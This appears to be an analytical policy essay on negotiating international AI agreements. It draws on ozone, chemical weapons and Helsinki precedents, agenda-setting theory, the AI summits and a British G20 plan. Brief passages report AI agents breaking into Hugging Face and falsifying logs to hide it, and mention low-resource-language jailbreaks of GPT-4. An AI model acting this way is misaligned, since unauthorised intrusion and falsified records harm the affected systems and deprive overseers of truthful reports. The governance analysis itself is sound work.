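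Critics suspect that the companies want the exemption for other reasons, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A broad exemption would be hard to justify, because companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could also tell one another their release plans and prices. A narrow exemption could list the permitted subjects, require an official to attend and expire after a year or two.

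The host of international talks should avoid asking companies for a joint position on limits. It can instead ask each company the same questions separately and let governments compare the answers.

### Why DuPont changed its mind about ozone

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, but it disputed the evidence for another decade. In 1980 American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist further regulation. Around the same time DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes.

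The industry changed its position in September 1986, three months before negotiations on a protocol began. The Alliance announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity, and DuPont backed a global limit soon afterwards. DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

The American government went further than the industry had asked, proposing a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts of up to 95 percent. European governments, whose producers included Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, wanted much smaller cuts. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed on 16 September 1987, required developed countries to halve consumption by the end of the century.

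Historians disagree about DuPont's reasons. One explanation is profit. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that a global rule suited DuPont because CFCs had become a cheap commodity and the company was well placed to sell more expensive substitutes. Some European officials suspected this at the time. Another explanation is fear that the United States would regulate alone. Environmental campaigners had sued the American regulator, which was under pressure to act by 1987, and a treaty would impose similar costs on European competitors. The third is the scientific evidence, since British researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

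DuPont's actions in March 1988 count against the simplest profit explanation, that it wanted a ban in order to sell substitutes. On 4 March its chairman wrote to three American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions. A company that wanted a ban would have had little reason to send that letter. Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. DuPont probably supported a limit in 1986 because it faced the threat of American regulation and hoped for a market in substitutes, and it probably decided on the 1988 phase-out because of the new evidence.

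The important point for AI is that American negotiators asked for more than the industry had offered. The companies had accepted slower growth, but the government sought deep cuts. If it had let the Alliance write the agenda, the Montreal talks might have covered little more than a cap on future production capacity.

### The chemical industry at Canberra

A ban on chemical weapons required the cooperation of companies that did not sell them, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ink, for example, but an army can turn it into mustard gas. Negotiators in Geneva, who had been working on a treaty since the early 1980s, knew that inspectors would have to enter civilian factories, and the companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets.

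Australia invited governments and industry to a meeting on chemical weapons in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. Officials from 66 countries attended, along with representatives of the world's main chemical producers. The industry's reputation had suffered because Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population with the help of materials from Western firms. In a joint statement, the industry representatives opposed chemical weapons and offered to work with governments on a global ban.

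The Canberra conference was not meant to produce a treaty text, and it did not. Governments kept the drafting in Geneva, where industry continued to advise on how inspections could work. Several countries ran trial inspections to find out what inspectors needed to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, protects confidential business information and sets stricter rules for more dangerous chemicals. Inspectors normally have at most 24 hours at plants that handle the least strictly controlled group of listed chemicals.

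These limits helped the companies and probably also made the treaty possible. The American chemical industry later lobbied the Senate to approve it, partly because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and American exporters would have lost sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate gave its consent in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

The chemical weapons and CFC cases are precedents for different parts of an AI agreement. Under the chemical weapons treaty, companies had to accept inspections but could keep selling almost everything they made. AI developers would be in a similar position if they had to test models and report incidents, and a conference like Canberra could work out how to protect their secrets. A limit on the pace of development is more like the CFC case, since it restricts the product itself. But DuPont could hope to sell a replacement,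 and frontier developers have none to offer. They would therefore give up more by sincerely supporting such a limit, and governments should ask for correspondingly better evidence that their support is sincere.

### Safeguards for a host

Canberra suggests the most useful safeguard, which is to hear companies in one session and draft the text in another. Companies can use the first session to explain what a rule would cost and what evidence they could provide. Only governments attend the second. A delegation that needs a company engineer on call while drafting can ask specific questions without showing the engineer its instructions. It can also ask a competitor the same questions, since a competitor is likely to know whether something described as impossible is only expensive.

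Disclosure matters most before the agenda is set. A host can publish the companies' written proposals alongside its first draft, so that other governments can see who proposed which wording and which suggestions were dropped. It can require every expert to declare employers, shareholdings and recent funding. Evaluators should declare their contracts with the companies they evaluate and state who may delete passages from their reports. Where trade secrets prevent publication, the host can at least describe in general terms what it withheld.

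Given the experience with the Seoul commitments, any new company pledge should include a deadline for each report, thresholds that several companies share, and someone outside the companies who announces which of them have complied. The Paris signatories have promised a public repository of test results, which would also be a good place to record missing reports.

A host should also invite the victims of AI incidents, not only the companies that caused them. Hugging Face could tell negotiators what it learned from OpenAI and how long it had to wait. A hospital or a national health agency could do the same after an attack. Their evidence, which developers have little reason to volunteer, would help governments decide what an incident report must contain.

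Sponsorship is the easiest role to restrict because a host can often do without it. The next test is the June 2027 summit in Geneva. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported its broad outline in August. A useful rule there would prevent sponsors from getting speaking places, early access to drafts or private meetings with delegates in return for their money. It would also have to cover side events and receptions, since a company barred from paying for the main venue could still pay for an event nearby. If poorer delegations need company money to attend, Switzerland could collect it in a common fund and decide who receives it.

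## Writing the agenda and the mandate

An agenda lists what governments will discuss, and a mandate also specifies what their talks must produce. Both are usually short, but they are very hard to change once talks have begun. For that reason, officials from 34 countries spent 199 days in Finland in 1972 and 1973 preparing them for a single conference.

Drafters choose which subjects to include and what to call them. A new name can signal that some subjects will be dropped. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as crime and weapons, not on bias or free speech. The institute continued to test frontier models, so a negotiator who notices a new term should check what else has changed.

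Drafters also order the subjects and may explicitly exclude some. The UN dialogue is limited to non-military AI, so participants can discuss human oversight in a hospital but not on a battlefield. The mandate can also name an outcome, such as a treaty, or leave it open. Naming a treaty gives the talks a clear purpose, but it also gives any government that doesn't want one a reason to keep the talks from starting.

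### How the order of votes can pick the winner

The order of options matters most when a group votes on them two at a time. Suppose three blocs of equal size have to choose the main subject of an AI conference. The options are incident reporting (X), shared testing of frontier models (Y), and help for countries that have little AI (Z).

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
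| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, blocs 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a cycle, so each option would lose a majority vote against one of the others.

A chair can therefore choose the winner by holding it back until the last vote. If the blocs vote first on X against Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If they start with Y against Z, Y wins and then loses to X. If they start with Z against X, Z wins and then loses to Y.

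This assumes that each bloc votes for whichever of the two options it prefers. If the blocs know one another's rankings and the first vote is X against Y, they can see that X would then lose to Z, while Y would beat Z. The first vote is therefore a choice between Z and Y, so bloc 1 votes for Y, its second choice, to avoid Z, its last. Y wins. The chair can still get Z, but only by putting Y against Z first and leaving X for last.

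Such circles may be rare. If each bloc is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others, the chance of a circle is 12 in 216, or about 6 percent. Otherwise, one option beats each of the others and wins these votes in any order.

### The flying club experiment

The best-known test of agenda control began in a large flying club that had to decide which planes its members would fly. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) explains that members had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred and were to choose one by majority vote at a single meeting. Two members, the economist Charles Plott and the law professor Michael Levine, had preferences of their own and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

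*Dimensions of Parallelism* (Plott, 1986) reports that the agenda was designed to lead the club to the fleet that one member liked best, and that nobody else knew this. The club chose that fleet, but it might have done so anyway, so the two researchers tested the agenda in a laboratory.

The researchers gave participants fewer options than the club had faced and labelled them with letters, so that opinions about aircraft wouldn't interfere. Each participant received a payment that depended on which letter the group chose, and knew only their own payments. The researchers based the payments on preferences that club members had reported in a questionnaire after the meeting, with some changes to make agenda control harder. The groups then voted using an agenda with the same mathematical structure as the club's. When the researchers changed the agenda but kept the payments the same, the groups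 made different choices.

Plott cautions that we can conclude the agenda decided the club's vote only if members' real preferences were close to those in the laboratory and people vote on planes as they vote on options labelled with letters. To address another doubt, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) let groups discuss their choice more freely, and found that the agenda was still a predominant influence. These results are harder to apply to diplomats, because they usually know a good deal about one another's positions and can adjourn to ask for instructions.

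An early place on the agenda can be an advantage when a group votes on several separate proposals instead of choosing one. A later experiment, Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that committee members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals. Chairs who controlled the order used it to benefit themselves, but other members did little to punish them, partly because the chairs returned favours more often than anyone else. If a government's subject comes last on such a list, its partners may already have what they wanted and have less reason to support it.

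### Why the first draft matters more under consensus

Most AI forums either work by consensus or avoid formal decisions, so a chair rarely gets to arrange votes like these. Under consensus, each government compares the draft with having no text at all. Suppose all three blocs prefer any of X, Y and Z to no text. If the draft is X, bloc 2, which likes X least, can block it only by risking the whole agreement. Bloc 3 is in the same position if the draft is Y. Whoever writes the first draft can therefore choose any text that every government prefers to failure.

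A government that can accept having no deal is in a stronger negotiating position. Plott studied this in the committees that shared out landing rights at four busy American airports in the 1970s. All the airlines had to agree, and nobody was sure what the regulator would do if they didn't. In experiments modelled on the committees, Plott and his colleagues found that the results changed when they kept participants' preferences the same but changed what would happen if they failed to agree. Participants found it hard to keep a large share unless they would also have done well without a deal.

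A country with its own AI developers can often regulate them at home if talks fail. A country that relies on foreign models has fewer alternatives, so it has more reason to accept a draft it dislikes. A drafter should find out how each government expects to manage without an agreement before deciding how much to ask of it.

France made good use of early drafting before the Helsinki conference on European security, though it had no more formal power than Ireland or Luxembourg. The nine members of the European Community prepared common draft mandates for the committees. According to a French memorandum in Bürgisser and Zala's collection of diplomatic documents, *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, most of these drafts came from French papers, and the other eight members had in fact aligned themselves with France.

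A consensus rule also gives governments a reason to keep subjects off the agenda. Once an unwelcome subject is on the agenda, a government may have to block an entire text to defeat a proposal about it, perhaps in public and on the last night of negotiations. Objecting to the subject months earlier is much easier. But other governments can do the same, and if they all insist on their exclusions, there may be nothing left to discuss.

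### The AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summit series has no permanent agenda, so each host has been able to choose a new name and theme. These have moved steadily away from the dangers of frontier models.

| Summit | Name and main themes | Who supported the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit: misuse and loss of control of frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major power present |
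| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit: safety, innovation, inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU at leaders' level, 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit: people, planet, progress | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power |

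The Bletchley summit had the narrowest agenda. Its declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. In Seoul, the hosts gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety, though companies also made commitments on frontier risks there. At the Paris summit, safety was only one part of the theme of trust.

The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had different complaints. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Adding more about catastrophic risks might have helped win over Britain, but probably not the United States.

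A year later in New Delhi, one of the summit's seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI." The declaration relied on voluntary measures, and the United States signed it even though its delegation rejected global governance of AI there. Wide support for a voluntary declaration like this is weak evidence that governments agree on what to do about frontier models.

Critics see the change of themes as a loss. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because governments had not treated the security risks and the speed of progress as urgent. Companies' summit commitments support this criticism. In Seoul, developers promised to define risks they would not tolerate. In New Delhi, they promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The New Delhi promises are useful, but they do not replace limits on dangerous models.

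Many poorer countries had reason to welcome the change. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. A government whose doctors and farmers cannot use AI in their own languages is already dealing with exclusion from the technology, while loss of control over AI is still mostly a possibility. An agenda limited to loss of control would give that government little reason to attend.

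Both views are partly right. Leaders seem to give frontier risks less time than they did in 2023. But the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes, which both grew out of the early summits, have continued, so the technical work has not depended on the summit's theme. Some subjects also belong on both agendas. In 2023 researchers found that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu often bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Testing models in more languages would therefore help with both safety and access.

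The Swiss plan for Geneva in June 2027 is meant to accommodate both groups. According to NDTV (2026), its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who announced them, argued that responsible innovation and technological progress reinforce each other. They often do, but releasing a risky model more slowly sacrifices some progress for safety. If the summit produces only one declaration, Swiss drafters can use a general sentence to avoid choosing between the two. That would be harder if they had to write a separate text for each priority.

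### What governments asked for at the UN

The best recent evidence of how priorities differ comes from the UN's consultation, which received over 1,500 submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

A drafter should be cautious with these rankings because people and organisations chose whether to write in, so the submissions are not a representative sample of world opinion. A government's first choice also does not show how strongly it feels or what it ranked second. Some governments that chose capacity-building may care almost as much about safety, and a few rich governments may have put safety first. Organisers planning a negotiation would need to ask what each government would accept in return for support on its main subject.

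The meaning of capacity-building also matters. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel defines the gap between countries as one of influence over how AI develops, as well as access to it. On that definition, capacity includes data centres, skilled people, and officials who can govern the technology. Training a health ministry to test a model before buying it would count as capacity-building and would also make patients safer. Paying for more computing power would do much less for safety.

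The UN dialogue put opportunities and the AI divide before safety and human rights, but gave each of the four themes its own plenary. Because the meeting had no agreement to negotiate, this was a reasonable response to the consultation. In talks meant to produce a text, giving four themes equal standing would leave 193 governments with many points to disagree on.

### "Super intelligence" and the meaning of an incident

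Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI but use different terms for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after the September 2026 summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's list of results, published the same weekend, still used "AI".

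The difference in terms has done no visible harm so far, because both governments seem to mean AI in general. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If a binding text covered "super intelligence incidents" without defining the term, a government embarrassed by an incident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. The simplest solution is a sentence saying that the two terms mean the same thing in that document, which would let Trump and China each keep their preferred term.

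"Incident" is harder to define. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel. Experts interviewed by VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include unexpected behaviour during research as well as deliberate attacks using AI.

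These answers lead to different results for the same event. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Triolo's trigger and Sisson's first category would cover the break-in, but Chan's might not if the damage was small. None of the three would clearly cover a person who copied a frontier model from a company's servers without using AI, although that theft could be more dangerous than the break-in.

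California's law on frontier AI could supply wording, but its definition of a critical incident also has gaps. The law requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not qualify as one. It might qualify under the category for models that deceive their developer, but that category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The two governments' lawyers could disagree at length over what counts as a "safety exercise".

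A better definition would start from the purpose of the channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. On this view, the most important criterion is whether the other side could mistake an event for an attack. A harmless intrusion into a power grid would deserve a call within the hour, while a much more expensive failure at an online shop might not. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

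The military understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting has the same weakness. According to the Singapore news site AsiaOne, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. "Involved" covers both a commander who approves every target and an officer who switches on a system and lets it choose targets. If the two governments ever put the understanding in writing, they will need to define that word more carefully than the rest of the sentence.

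### The bargain in the Helsinki mandate

The mandate of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe is the best example of one that gave rival governments something each wanted. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and a permanent European security body. Western governments wanted people and information to move more freely between East and West. Poland's communist government regarded this freer movement as "ideological infiltration", according to documents in Bürgisser and Zala.

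Preparatory talks opened on 22 November 1972 at Dipoli, a student building outside Helsinki. Davy writes in *Dipoli 1972–3* that governments had planned an ambassadors' "tea party" to find out whether a conference was feasible. Western negotiators soon turned it into a negotiation because they did not want the Soviet Union to get a conference full of generalities. They also refused to fix an opening date until the talks had produced results they could accept, which put pressure on Moscow because it was impatient to start.

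The delegations sorted their proposals into groups that became known as baskets. *CSCE's Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations (1973)*, which all the participants accepted on 8 June, divides the work into security, economic and scientific co-operation, humanitarian matters, and follow-up to the conference. The security basket lists ten principles, including the inviolability of frontiers, which Moscow wanted, and respect for human rights. States were to apply all ten "equally and unreservedly", so a government could not accept only the ones it liked.

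Much of the bargaining was about single words. Canada defended the NATO phrase "freer movement", while the members of the European Community preferred the softer "human contacts". The final text uses "Human Contacts" as the heading, and under it the committee had to prepare proposals for "freer movement and contacts". The verbs also differ in strength. The security committee had to submit proposals for announcing large military manoeuvres in advance, but it only had to study the question of announcing other military movements. The economic committee "could" discuss most-favoured-nation treatment, which is a promise to give a country trade terms as good as those given to any other country.

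The mandate left open what should follow the conference. It assigned that question to a committee, to be considered in light of the progress made, rather than creating the permanent body that Moscow wanted. It also let the committees draft declarations, recommendations, resolutions or any other kind of final document. Troop reductions went to the separate talks in Vienna, so the dispute over Hungary's status could not hold up the conference.

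The 35 leaders signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. Smith argues in *Preparing for Helsinki* that without Western tactics at Dipoli, the Final Act would have contained no provisions on human rights and human contacts, and that the Soviet Union never fully regained the initiative afterwards. Davy agrees that the detailed agenda settled much of the Final Act in advance. British diplomats had an interest in praising their own preparation, but the Polish documents support their account, because the agreed mandate included the subjects Poland had feared.

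Good drafting was only one reason for the success. West Germany had signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970 that accepted the existing borders, and the four powers in charge of Berlin had settled their main dispute there in 1971. The Final Act was also not legally binding, and some of its negotiators thought it worth little. Bürgisser and Zala found a parody by Roy Reeve, a young British delegate, in which the states declare that "they are not committed to anything". People in Eastern Europe later used the Act's human rights provisions against their governments, though historians still disagree about how much this helped end communist rule.

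### The fissile material mandate

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Fissile material here means the plutonium and highly enriched uranium needed to build them. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find out what negotiating mandate its members would accept.

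The resulting mandate, in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995), is only three sentences long. It requires a committee to negotiate a treaty that is "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". It does not mention the fissile material that countries already have. In his covering report, Shannon noted that some governments read the mandate as covering only future production, while others thought it allowed talks on past production too. All agreed that any government could raise the question in the committee.

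The main dispute was whether to cover existing stocks of fissile material. According to UNIDIR's *Fissile Material Negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament* (2009), the five recognised nuclear powers and India wanted to leave them out, while Pakistan, Egypt and others wanted them covered. Pakistan believed that India had more material and that a ban on future production alone would therefore make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. The Soviet Union had rejected an American missile freeze in 1964 for the same reason.

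The committee did not meet until August 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. It negotiated for three weeks and never met again. The conference has to agree on a programme of work every year, and it could not do so for the next decade. It adopted one in 2009, but Pakistan kept the talks from starting. *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) reports that in 2014 Pakistan's ambassador repeated his country's opposition to any treaty that ignored stocks, and complained that the United States and others had lifted nuclear trade restrictions on India but not on Pakistan. Two years later, according to an informed source quoted by Arms Control Today, Pakistan wanted the mandate to say explicitly that the talks would consider stocks, not merely that they might. Twenty-five years after Shannon's report, *No clear path forward for Fissile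 Material Cut-off Treaty* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2020) found no progress towards opening negotiations.

The nuclear powers would probably have refused a mandate that included stocks, and Pakistan and Egypt would probably have refused one that left them out. Shannon's choice to leave the question open made agreement possible in 1995, but the ambiguity failed later because stocks mattered most to Pakistan, which had a veto. The Helsinki mandate also left open a Soviet demand, for a permanent body, but Moscow could wait for an answer because it was getting text on frontiers, while Pakistan was getting nothing besides the possible inclusion of stocks.

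At Helsinki, governments described the subjects in detail but left the form of the result open, while in Geneva they specified a verifiable treaty but left the most disputed subject vague. The Helsinki approach seems better for AI, because governments are closer to agreeing on incident reports and testing than on a binding treaty. A mandate on training limits could also face a version of the stocks problem. If it covered only future training, countries behind in AI might see it as a way to preserve the leader's advantage, so the drafters would have to decide early whether the limits also apply to existing models.

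### When linkage helps and when it blocks

Both the Helsinki baskets and the disputes that stopped the fissile material talks linked subjects. An example with two governments, A and B, shows why linking can lead to different results. The numbers are each government's gain or loss compared with no agreement.

| Proposal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | +4 | −1 |
| Help with testing | −1 | +3 |
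| Both together | +3 | +2 |
| Both, plus advanced chips for B | −3 | +7 |

Neither of the first two proposals can succeed alone, because one government would lose, but together they benefit both. A would lose another 6 points if the chips were added, so it would refuse the whole package, and B would miss out on the 2 points it could have gained. B might still insist on chips if it expected A to concede. Linkage therefore helps when the governments value the subjects differently, as they did at Helsinki, and blocks agreement when one of them would lose more from the added subject than it gains from everything else.

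Linking subjects also helps when they depend on each other. In Plott's airport study, a separate committee dealt with each airport, but an airline might want to take off from Chicago only if it could land in Washington. The committees handled such connections badly. Incident reports and testing methods are similarly connected. A warning that a model can break into hospital systems is much more useful if the government that receives it can repeat the test.

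Governments in the Conference on Disarmament linked negotiations on separate subjects. Many states without nuclear weapons would not support a fissile material treaty until there was a timetable for abolishing nuclear weapons. China, later backed by Russia, wanted talks on preventing an arms race in space, partly because of American plans for missile defence. The United States refused to negotiate a treaty on space. Because the Conference decided by consensus, any government could block all the talks, and each new link gave another government a reason to do so.

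In 2000 the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, tried to combine these demands into a package, as the Helsinki negotiators had done. According to UNIDIR, he proposed four committees. Two would negotiate, one on a fissile material treaty and the other on guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. The other two would only exchange views on nuclear disarmament and examine proposals on space. Governments that cared most about disarmament or space might help to finish a fissile material treaty and get only a discussion in return. At Helsinki, by contrast, all the baskets led to the same final meeting, so each side could refuse to sign until it had seen the results of the other baskets.

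When a subject is proposed for inclusion in an agreement, the host can ask its supporters whether they would reject the whole agreement if the subject were left out. If they would not, the subject can go into separate talks on its own timetable, as troop reductions did in 1973. If they would, the host should find out whether any government would rather have no agreement than one that includes the subject. If any would, a smaller agenda or a different group of participants is more likely to succeed than a cleverly worded mandate.

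## The United Kingdom's preparation for a G20 agreement on AI

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December, and Burnham will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he does not yet have a mandate for the compact. In early November he had told The Economist that getting the United States and China to agree on supervising AI "feels challenging", as Hornung (2026) reported in *Burnham*.

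### The four guardrails and the letter behind them

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails on which Burnham wants urgent international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
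- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Negotiators could start on incident reports and independent checks at once, because many governments want to share reports and the Paris declaration of November already covers testing by outside experts. The guardrail on control is much harder to put into an agreement. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will do what its developer wants, so a government that agreed to this guardrail would be promising a result it may not be able to deliver. It could instead promise an action, such as requiring developers to show that their staff can stop a model during training. Burnham has not proposed any such specific duty.

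Burnham's warning drew on de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's directors had sent him the day before. The letter concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The directors thought this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

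The institute is well placed to judge. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. But it is part of the British government, and Burnham reportedly asked for a letter setting out its gravest concerns in time for his hearing. That gives officials in Washington or Beijing an easy reason to discount the letter, even if it is right. The UN's scientific panel has members from every region, so if its next report reached a similar conclusion, Britain would do better to cite that report abroad.

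### The promised standards and the calls to company leaders

Burnham's office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 December. In early December, Politico still described the standards as under discussion or in development. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, thought fully formed standards would take years.

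Anything published before the Miami summit is therefore likely to be an outline. It could still be useful if it specified what developers must report, how soon they must report it, and what access evaluators need. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a possible model for the reporting deadline, as it would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. However, the government has so far promised only to review whether the bill's new rules should cover its own services. The most prominent recent attack was on one of these, the Department for Work and Pensions.

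Two days before the hearing, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked both what they were seeing in their research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI a few days later. Burnham's office did not publish the answers or mention a call to any Chinese developer. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the first outside comments on the British plan came from American companies and a British subsidiary of another.

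### The argument inside the British government

Politico interviewed officials, ministers, other politicians and technology executives about the plan, many of them anonymously. According to enikos.gr, a Greek news site that retold Politico's article, Burnham and his team worked out the four principles in a hurry over the weekend before the hearing. One official had the impression that Burnham did not care about AI when he took office in July. Some officials suspected that he simply needed news to fill the 90-minute hearing.

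Burnham's allies rejected that view. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary until the government abolished her department in the summer, recalled that ministers had discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 year before he took over. Another source thought the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had persuaded him that the danger was now serious. Both explanations can be true, because the government could have planned the policy long before and still drafted its wording in a hurry.

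The wording is the bigger problem for other governments. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, thought the four principles needed a lot of work. A Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. The criticism is fair, given that the plan's author wants "urgent" agreement, but Britain still has time to answer it because detailed talks are not due to begin until the new year.

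Some people in government have a clearer, two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards, which AI companies could largely supervise themselves. It would then seek a formal global agreement on regulation, which the plan's supporters expect the United States, China or both to resist. One senior figure wanted to approach this through something like the coalition of the willing for Ukraine, and another thought success would be a great victory for middle powers. But Politico pointed out that the Ukraine coalition had spent nearly two years preparing a post-war security arrangement that did not yet exist.

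Ministers have also decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a British rule that other countries might not match, but it also means Britain will ask others to accept duties it hasn't imposed on its own companies. Britain is also giving up the threat of domestic regulation. A similar American threat gave DuPont a reason to support an international limit in the ozone talks.

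Britain may not have much of a threat to give up in negotiations. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A developer could respond by keeping its best model out of Britain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that it is already unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain will have access to the most advanced AI, which a few American and Chinese companies control. Britain cannot easily build its own, because some data centres face a 15-year wait for an electricity connection and industrial power costs three times as much as in the United States.

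### What the other members have already accepted

The Trump administration seems to object more to international bodies and binding rules than to checks on AI developers. President Donald Trump's public position leaves little room for a global scheme. According to Associated Press (2026), he posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But in November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, and his White House has an accord with six American companies that includes independent audits. A British text that borrowed the accord's audits would be harder for the administration to reject than one that created an institution.

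China has been more willing to support coordination. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control are close to Burnham's first guardrail, but he did not offer to slow development. China also prefers to govern AI mainly through the UN, so Chinese negotiators could agree with much of what Burnham wants and still ask why the G20 should decide it.

British drafters will have to build on the Carolina Principles of September. These favour existing regulators and prioritise demonstrated harm over hypothetical risk, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Burnham's greatest concern, an AI that improves itself beyond human control, is the kind of risk the principles give lower priority. The ministers also announced an "AI Prosperity Compact" on training and partnerships with business, so Burnham will be offering the G20 its second AI compact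 in little over a year.

The Carolina Principles still leave Burnham some openings. A cyberattack that takes a ministry's services offline is a demonstrated harm, so a duty to report such attacks would fit the September text, and existing regulators could collect the reports. Independent checks are a little harder to fit in, but regulators already require them for aircraft and medicines. British negotiators could present both as ways of carrying out the principles and leave self-improving AI for a separate discussion. They would give up the most urgent part of Burnham's case in return for a much better chance of American consent.

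South Africa and Russia also need early attention. South Africa had no part in the September text, so British officials should not assume that it will accept the Carolina Principles as a starting point. Russia backed the principles, but Burnham has said that sanctions will keep Vladimir Putin out of Britain. Under a consensus rule, Russia can block an agreement whoever represents it.

### How far the comparison with 2009 holds

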